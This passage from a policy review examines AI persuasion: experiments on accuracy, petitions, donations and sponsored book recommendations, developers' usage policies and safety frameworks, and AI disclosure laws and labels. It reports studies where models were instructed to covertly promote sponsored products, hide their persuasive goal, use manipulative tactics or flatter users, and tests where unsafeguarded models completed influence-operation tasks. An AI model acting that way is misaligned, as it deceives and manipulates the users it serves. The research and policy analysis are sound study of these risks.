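Many of those claims were false. An automated checker rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. A smaller proportion of claims were accurate where models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it had other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. With those combinations, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

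Falsehood itself does not seem to make text more persuasive. When told to use fabricated information, the largest Llama model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Training on successful conversations, which had not made the models more persuasive, raised the share of accurate claims by almost five points. It therefore seems possible to make a persuasive model more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

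Listeners are poor at catching the errors. In the 2026 contest, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Since ordinary campaigning is often misleading too, a voter who talks to one of the more accurate models might end up better informed than one who reads a campaign leaflet.

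Errors may also be more common on one side. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers told every model to rely on facts. If rival campaigns used the same model with the same instructions, one might therefore spread more falsehoods than the other without intending to.

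### Signatures, donations and purchases

Signing a real petition takes more commitment than moving a slider in a survey. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

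The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, and mixing all the techniques increased it the most, by 23.7. Further analysis suggested that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who already did. Campaigns similarly urge their own supporters to vote, but voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, so these figures are a weak guide to turnout.

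AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' four 2026 experiments. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

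The largest effects so far come from experiments on shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers who used a search page with sponsored books near the top picked one 22.4 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. A chatbot that showed those books first but described them neutrally raised this only to 26.8 per cent. When the chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2 per cent of readers chose one, and fewer than a quarter reported noticing any bias. Even when the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book. The results were similar for all five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant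 difference.

The readers had little to lose, and many of the sponsored books may have suited them well enough. They were about as likely as other readers to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But the experiment resembles ordinary use more closely than the political experiments do, because people often ask a chatbot what to buy.

None of these experiments separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues attempted this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

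In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the first version contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent from the second. Yet the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. Persuasion tended to be less successful when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when an argument was already failing. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A company that tests its model only on British voters therefore learns little about how it will influence Indian investors.

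### Reaching people outside a paid survey

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to have the conversation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that a message must reach people before it can persuade them, that attention is scarce, and that mass persuasion is hard whoever writes the text.

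*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports estimates from two survey experiments that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with chatbots, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The same research found, however, that traditional methods currently scale better.

Suppose Berg's campaign sends 40,000 opening texts and one voter in fifty, or 800 people, replies and stays for a proper conversation. If the bot shifted opinion by 21 percentage points, as the best conversations about basic income did, it would gain about 170 supporters. This could decide a close local race, but the estimate is generous because it assumes that unpaid voters are as attentive as paid participants and that opinions of the tram are as easy to change as opinions of basic income.

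Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

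The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote, the covert campaign would have gained about 10 people in 1,000, but the margin of error includes zero.

In a separate survey experiment, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on basic income by about 0.8 standard deviations, but in daily use the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics for conversation. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered the subject. Among those who did encounter an argument, opinions moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades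 less than a sustained exchange. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A determined company might achieve more than Velez and colleagues, who deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train it to persuade. Still, their results support the sceptics on reach, at least for politics. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Developers have since released stronger models than those used in most of these experiments, but that does not make people more interested in politics.

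The sceptical case is weaker when the user starts the conversation and wants advice. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a book is already giving it the attention that a campaign struggles to get. The sceptical case is also weaker as a claim about the text itself, since the same models that had little effect in passing encounters were highly persuasive once people had a real conversation with them.

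### Where a rule could act

A rule that covered only models above a certain size would miss much of the danger. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, but the reward model made it as persuasive as a leading commercial system. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable conversations could try the same method.

Rules on training could cover the companies whose post-training makes the largest difference. A government might require them to measure how persuasive a new model is and to disclose any training meant to make it more persuasive. But the instruction to use facts and evidence added about as many points as the reward model did, and any deployer can write such an instruction without training a model. Berg's campaign, for example, could make its bot more persuasive with a one-sentence instruction.

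The case for requiring accuracy is better. Listeners rarely notice false claims, so the responsibility must fall on providers and deployers. Fabrication also did not increase persuasiveness, which suggests that an honest campaign would lose little by complying. However, the rule would leave the models' advantage over human persuaders largely intact.

Lawmakers could also regulate the conversation itself. Limiting the length and speed of replies removed the models' lead over the debaters, but the same limit would hamper a bot that explains how to register to vote. A ban on personalised political messages may be justified on privacy grounds, though personalisation added less than a point of persuasive effect in the largest experiments. A ban on manipulative tactics would protect people's ability to deliberate. An authority would need separate evidence to find out whether the tactics had changed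 anyone's mind, because how often they are used is a poor guide to whether they work.

For political persuasion, the field experiment points most clearly to rules on distribution, meaning how many people a bot may contact and who may place political messages in an assistant that people use for other things. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask public chatbots the same questions over time and look for a political shift in the answers. Such audits would work less well for a campaign's private text messages. In shopping, the company running the assistant often controls both the recommendation and the audience, so a rule on paid recommendations could apply directly to that company.

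## Developers' own rules on release and use

Companies that develop language models restrict some persuasive uses without waiting for legislation, and they can revise their rules quickly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists 14 rounds of changes since February 2021, the latest in force since 20 November 2026. The companies wrote the early versions of their rules before anyone had good evidence about persuasion.

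### From testing to suspension

Before releasing a new model, a provider's staff test whether it would help with forbidden uses. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 prompts. Half are harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and half are legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material, so a model that refused everything would score only 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. They scored lower, at 94 and 90 per cent, in longer simulated conversations about influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion with fake people or invented content.

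Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The safeguards were thus preventing much of the misuse the models were capable of.

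Customers must accept the usage policy to get access, so the company can act against a use that breaks the policy even if it breaks no law. The company also trains the model to follow the policy by rewarding replies that decline forbidden requests and help with permitted ones. Training makes refusals more likely but does not guarantee them, as the scores of 90 and 94 per cent show.

After release, the company monitors how people use the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find signs of violations, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. The company may then warn customers, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar sequence, in which repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account. Google and OpenAI both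 let users appeal.

OpenAI once also reviewed customers' applications before they went live. It stopped making customers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register applications in November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT. Since then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring. A reviewer could ask a developer what an application was for, but someone monitoring it has to infer this from the traffic. OpenAI has recently restored prior approval, but only for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models.

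Suspension can work quickly against a visible offender. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman then running for president. But the political group that commissioned the bot planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

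### Three policies on campaigning and bots

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with broad bans, citing uncertainty about the technology, but their rules have since diverged. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI barred applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Anthropic prohibited the same uses because generative AI was relatively new.

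Anthropic dropped its blanket ban in September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The replacement prohibited uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, forbids mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. It also forbids fake personas, hidden sponsorship and false political claims, but its list of forbidden election uses no longer mentions targeting. Every chatbot that deals with the public must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

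OpenAI still bans political campaigning but has narrowed the definition. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noted that the formal policy banned all political campaigning, while in its election statement the company objected only to campaign messages produced at scale. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now uses the narrower definition. A campaign may use OpenAI's models for internal memos, research and speeches that a person will deliver. It may not use them to produce campaign texts or posts at scale, choose which voter receives which message or run a public chatbot. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. The company also refuses political advertisements in ChatGPT (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

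Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misleading claims about democratic processes and false claims that a human alone created content, in both cases only if the purpose is to deceive. Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The policy does not ban campaigning. Google's more specific election rules cover its own advertising and video platforms. For example, it requires political advertisers to disclose synthetic content (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

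| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech that a candidate will deliver | Permits it | Permits it | Has no specific rule |
| Mass campaign texts | Bans them | Permits them if they are truthful and do not hide their artificial origin | Has no specific rule |
| Public campaign chatbot | Bans it | Permits it if it discloses that it is an AI | Has no specific rule |
| Bot that claims to be human | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it if the purpose is to deceive |

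Anna Berg could therefore run her texting tool on Claude if it told voters it was an AI and was truthful, but she could not run it on an OpenAI model. The policies also differ when a volunteer asks the tool for a reply and sends it from a personal phone, a case that the European Union's duties to inform the voter do not cover. OpenAI bans individualised campaign messages for distribution even if a person reviews each one. Anthropic's rules probably allow the message, since a real supporter is sending it.

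The experiments on persuasion lend some support to OpenAI's approach, since its ban covers the sustained conversations in which models were most persuasive. But the ban also prevents poorly funded candidates from using the company's models to answer voters' questions. Anthropic's disclosure rule respects the voter's right to know, but the election experiments suggest that disclosure may not weaken the persuasion much.

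### Persuasion in safety frameworks

A company's usage policy restricts what customers do with a model, while its safety framework covers what the model is capable of. Under the framework, the company lists dangerous capabilities, tests new models for them and sets levels at which it must add safeguards or withhold the model. Providers and regulators have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs on the list.

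The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said that it would not release a model presenting more than a medium risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached medium for persuasion by April 2025. A rating one step higher would have blocked a release unless OpenAI could reduce the risk.

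That month OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks it tracks: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement does not specify which of these persuasion failed to meet. The last seems the most likely, because persuasion usually changes opinions gradually, and most of its effect in the contest with elite debaters had faded within ten months. It would be harder to argue that persuasion cannot be measured, at least in controlled conversations.

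OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its ban on campaigning, its investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. None of these sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company must stop a release. Fortune reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole. Some welcomed its clearer risk categories, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the revision was not "much of a commitment" because it generally did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

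In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company representative told the news site Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) applies the level to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, if the change is likely to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

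Google DeepMind first runs early-warning tests to estimate how close a model is to that level. If the model passes an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response. A model that reaches the level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the danger acceptably low. An internal body must approve the safety case before the model is released outside the company. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model's weights, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

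The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models takes some of this choice away from the companies. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), academics and industry stakeholders developed the voluntary code, and the final version appeared in July 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce these risks, and the code sets out a way to do so. Its 29 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

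Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other systemic risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI does not yet estimate how severe or probable the harm would be. The company considers its work on manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may be more suitable than testing beforehand. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

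OpenAI has good reason to emphasise monitoring, since a laboratory test cannot show how many people a campaign will reach. But monitoring detects manipulation only after someone has attempted it, and tests before release can show how much more persuasive a change in post-training has made a model. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the code, treats the two as complementary. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Office explained at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026 how companies could supplement their tests with information about a model's use and behaviour.

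### The limits of private rules

A harmful request and an innocent one can look identical. Suppose a student, a campaign volunteer and the operator of a hundred fake accounts each ask for 200 words in favour of the tram, written from a commuter's point of view. The model may give all three the same text. The operator does harm later, by posting it under false names on a network the provider cannot see. If the provider refuses all such requests to avoid helping the operator, it also fails the student. Anthropic moved away from its blanket ban because it was turning away legitimate users like the student.

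A provider cannot always tell whether a text breaks its policy by examining it more closely. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Monitoring also produces false alarms. If one in 100 of a million political conversations breaks the policy, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other conversations would flag 9,000 violations and 49,500 permitted conversations. The company would need human reviewers to separate them, or it would have to accept many unjust restrictions.

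Outsiders can rarely check how well a company enforces its rules. OpenAI has regularly published reports on misuse since February 2024, but these cover only the operations it has found. Bernard notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentioned none that used the company's own generative products. That could mean few people had tried, or that Google had missed those who did. Anthropic has published the data behind its tests for political bias, so other researchers can repeat them, but its election update gives only sample requests and scores for the 600 prompts. Companies can also grant private exceptions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for government customers, and OpenAI approves some otherwise forbidden uses case by case.

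None of these controls work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights may let others remove any safeguards. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibits disinformation, as Bernard reports, but Meta cannot monitor or suspend someone who downloads the weights and ignores the policy. This is why the group behind the Phillips bot could hope to continue without OpenAI.

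Withholding only the largest models would not solve the problem either, as the experiments with a small Llama model showed. Earlier work by Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, supports this conclusion. They collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets that companies had posted within weeks of each other, where one tweet in each pair had received more likes. They used the pairs to train smaller models to rewrite weak messages. These models outperformed systems 13 to 100 times their size on the researchers' tests, although likes are a poor measure of changed beliefs.

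A customer may also move to a less strict company, in which case the stricter one loses business without necessarily preventing the messages the customer wanted to send. In June 2026 Bernard found that Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibited use for political campaigns, while Elon Musk's company xAI had no clear election policy and its chatbot would endorse candidates.

### Marginal-risk clauses

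Some safety frameworks provide for this competition with a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company consider relaxing its safeguards when a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. The rationale is that another model adds little to a danger the public already faces. According to Uuk, the AI Office told signatories at the July 2026 meeting that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidence and procedures.

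OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements on four conditions. It must confirm that the risks have really changed, tell the public that it is adjusting its requirements, conclude that doing so will not make severe harm significantly more likely overall, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one of several ordinary factors in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, along with the scale of the release and the record of past misuse. Outsiders are therefore less likely to notice when a competitor's conduct has tipped the decision.

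A company can honestly argue that releasing its model adds little risk and still make matters worse. If one firm releases a manipulative model, a second may cite it to justify releasing its own, and a third may cite both. Each release adds little risk compared with the one before, but together they leave the public with three dangerous models and regulators without a strict company to hold up as an example. The added risk also depends on the baseline. The same model might greatly increase the danger of manipulation compared with a world without generative AI, which is Google DeepMind's baseline for its capability level, but hardly increase it compared with the models already on sale.

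Two equally persuasive models can pose different risks. An obscure open-weight model may argue as well as a popular assistant, but many people already ask the assistant for advice. A company that invoked a marginal-risk clause for manipulation would therefore need evidence of how widely the rival's model is used, as well as how persuasive it is. The AI Office could make its conditions more useful by requiring companies to publish that evidence.

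### Targeting the mechanism of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that most existing safeguards focus on harmful outcomes and pay too little attention to the process that leads to them. They propose that companies design safeguards by identifying the psychological mechanism through which a text influences someone, such as exploiting a bias, and the model features that make this possible.

El-Sayed and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between a bad process and a bad result. Honest persuasion can end badly, as when someone gives a child a nutritious meal for good reasons without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. On many philosophical accounts, manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them, because it fails to respect their autonomy, though other moral considerations may outweigh that wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that people willingly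 seek persuasion from fitness coaches and weight-loss services. A ban on all persuasive text would take these away.

Developers could try to limit manipulation by their models in several ways, though in 2024 these were proposals that still needed development and testing. A company could instruct its model to persuade without manipulating, or reward it for doing so in training. It could instruct a second model to check the first one's replies for manipulation, or train a classifier on labelled examples to do this. Testers could try to provoke manipulative replies before release, and researchers could study the model's internal workings for signs of manipulation.

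A filter based on topic would treat everything Berg's tool writes about the tram as political. A check on mechanisms would pass the message that gives the cost per household and stop the one that shames a widow into voting yes. A developer could apply the same standard to a campaign, a shop and a companion chatbot without knowing what the customer planned to do next. The developer also wouldn't have to establish what the model intended, a question Jones and Bergen consider hard to apply to language models at all. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative text by how it is likely to work on the reader.

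El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the boundary between persuasion and manipulation is blurred, and two people labelling examples for a classifier could reasonably disagree about many of them. Checking only for appeals to guilt and false urgency would also miss the method that has worked best in experiments, supplying large numbers of factual claims. Because El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresentation as manipulation, a thorough check would have to test those claims for accuracy. This may be the most valuable part of the check, since listeners seldom notice the errors themselves.

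Manipulative tactics did not reliably make Google DeepMind's model more persuasive, so the case for checking text for them rests mainly on people's right to make up their own minds. Such a check cannot detect deception that lies outside the text. If a hundred fake commuters each post a polite and accurate argument for a tram line, the provider has to detect the pattern of accounts, because the wording is unobjectionable.

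## Labels that tell people a text or a speaker is AI

Someone who reads a polite, accurate argument for a tram line cannot tell from the text that an AI wrote it and not a commuter. They could learn this from a disclosure label. Lawmakers have created two separate disclosure duties, one for conversation and one for published text. California passed a narrow version of the conversation duty years before the European Union adopted both.

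### California's bot law

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's bot bill after the 2016 US elections. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bill's legislative history suggests that it targeted deceptive bots in commerce and politics. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* reported that the law took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first state law of its kind.

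The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. To be liable, the user must intend to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The user must also aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

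A campaign bot in Los Angeles that poses as a neighbour and gives voters the wrong election date would break the law. If the bot poses as a neighbour but says only true things about a transport measure, the campaign can argue that it deceived nobody about the content. Since accurate claims can persuade as well as inaccurate ones, the law may leave out much effective persuasion by disguised bots. It also doesn't cover a companion chatbot that pretends to be human but sells nothing and never mentions an election.

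The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the intent requirement to make cases harder to prove. The statute sets no penalty of its own and gives individuals no right to sue. California's Attorney General can probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Online platforms are exempt. A company often cannot tell whether the person it is addressing is in California.

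No enforcement case appears to have become public in the law's first seven years. That could mean companies disclose their bots, or that nobody is checking. A bill to revise the law passed the State Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### When a chatbot must identify itself

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure that a speaker is AI since 2 August 2026, regardless of intent. The duty applies whether a bot's statements are true or false, and whether it is built for companionship or sales.

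The exception for cases where the AI is obvious is narrow. In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission tells providers to first identify the system's audience, including foreseeable but unintended users, and then to consider how well-informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is. The exception applies only if such a person would have almost no doubt that AI is involved, and it is not enough that most people have heard of chatbots.

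A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers passes this test, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not, because its users may think a person is replying. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others who might find the AI harder to recognise. Nearly every chatbot open to the general public therefore needs a notice.

One prominent notice before the conversation starts will usually be enough to tell people that a system is AI, but a sentence in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant" will not be. Companion chatbots and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat the notice from time to time. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

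### When a published text needs a label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label published text only if it concerns matters of public interest, but the Commission reads that phrase broadly. It covers politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. A weather service's AI-written storm warning counts, as does a lifestyle article about how diets affect a disease. A fantasy novel does not count, nor does an ordinary product description unless it makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

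Readers must be able to see the label without special software, so the hidden marks that providers add do not satisfy this duty. The label should appear at the start of the text.

The editorial exemption covers text that someone has checked and takes responsibility for. A reviewer with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, or an editor must exercise real control over it. Correcting the grammar, giving quick approval, or having another AI system review the text is not enough. If an editor approves an article and then has AI rewrite part of it, the exemption no longer applies.

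Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants the responsible person or organisation to be publicly identified, with contact details that are easy to find. Readers would then have someone to complain to or sue.

A newspaper that already employs editors can meet these conditions at little extra cost, but a website that publishes 500 generated articles a day would need a large staff to do so. The duty to label therefore falls mainly on publishers who put out more text than they check. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an unlabeled article qualifies for the exemption or breaks the rule.

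National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the European Court of Justice may read the Act differently.

### Four examples

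| Text | Does it need a notice or label? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot canvasses voters by text message | Yes, from the provider | It talks directly to the public, and some voters may take it for a volunteer |
| A news site posts an AI-written report on a council meeting that nobody has checked | Yes, from the site | It informs the public about local politics |
| A newspaper prints an AI-written opinion column after an editor has checked it | No | A person reviewed the substance and the newspaper takes responsibility |
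| Someone asks a chatbot to write a message and sends it to a friend | No | The text is private, and the friend is talking to a person |

Small changes in the facts can reverse these answers. The canvassing bot still needs its notice if staff could step in but seldom do, because the Commission requires more than the possibility of human review. A private individual who posts the council report as a hobby does not have to label it, but a blogger who regularly earns money from such posts must. The opinion column needs a label if the editor checked only its spelling. An AI agent that writes and sends the message to the friend itself must disclose that it is an AI.

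### Whether labels change what people believe

People who know that AI wrote a post may like it less and trust its author less, but still be persuaded by it. Experiments therefore have to measure agreement, trust and engagement separately.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels changed how much a message persuaded 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by about a tenth of a point between people who saw the AI label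 and people who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points.

In the published version of the study, 92 per cent of participants who saw a label believed it (Gallegos et al., 2026), so disbelief does not explain the result. Older people were a partial exception, reacting less favourably when told that the author was an AI rather than a person. Two important limits are that the label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust, and that the messages relied on evidence rather than personal appeals.

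A conversation might give people more reason to care who is speaking. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before the European rules began to apply. All of them talked with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw the European Union's "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

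Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when the instructions were disclosed. People in that group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, which the AI label did not cause.

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99 per cent said so afterwards. Under the Commission's test, a provider would still need to notify the public, because a few people might not realise. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not test how a notice affects people who would otherwise have been fooled.

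Evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when people think it is human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether or not people thought their partner was human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health information, describes a contrary result from Ballot and colleagues. In that study of 554 people, a conversation with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants believed they were talking to a human.

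Warnings about how a chatbot tends to behave have also had disappointing results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. But this warning did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends, though the experiment could not rule out a small effect. Nor did it reduce their sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them, which Ibrahim and colleagues suspect accounts for much of its influence.

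More specific information may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI adviser's manipulative tactics. People who used it were much less inclined than a control group to believe that the adviser had good intentions (by 0.84 standard deviations), and they intended to rely less on its advice (by 0.52 standard deviations). The second result measures only intention, so it is weaker evidence than the change in opinion that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

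These results support disclosing what a system is trying to do. Anna Berg's bot could open by saying, "I am an AI working for Anna Berg's campaign, and I will try to win your support for the tram." The effect might be smaller than in the experiment, where the card also revealed an instruction to deceive, and it might fade as voters got used to such notices. A dishonest campaign could misstate its bot's purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

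### Effects on trust and engagement

Labels have clearer effects on trust than on agreement. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, mainly because others considered their actions less legitimate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that trust fell whether or not people already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that the loss of trust was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

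The amount of detail in a label also matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed a small sample of 40 readers news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, but readers checked sources more often after either kind, as a regulator would hope.

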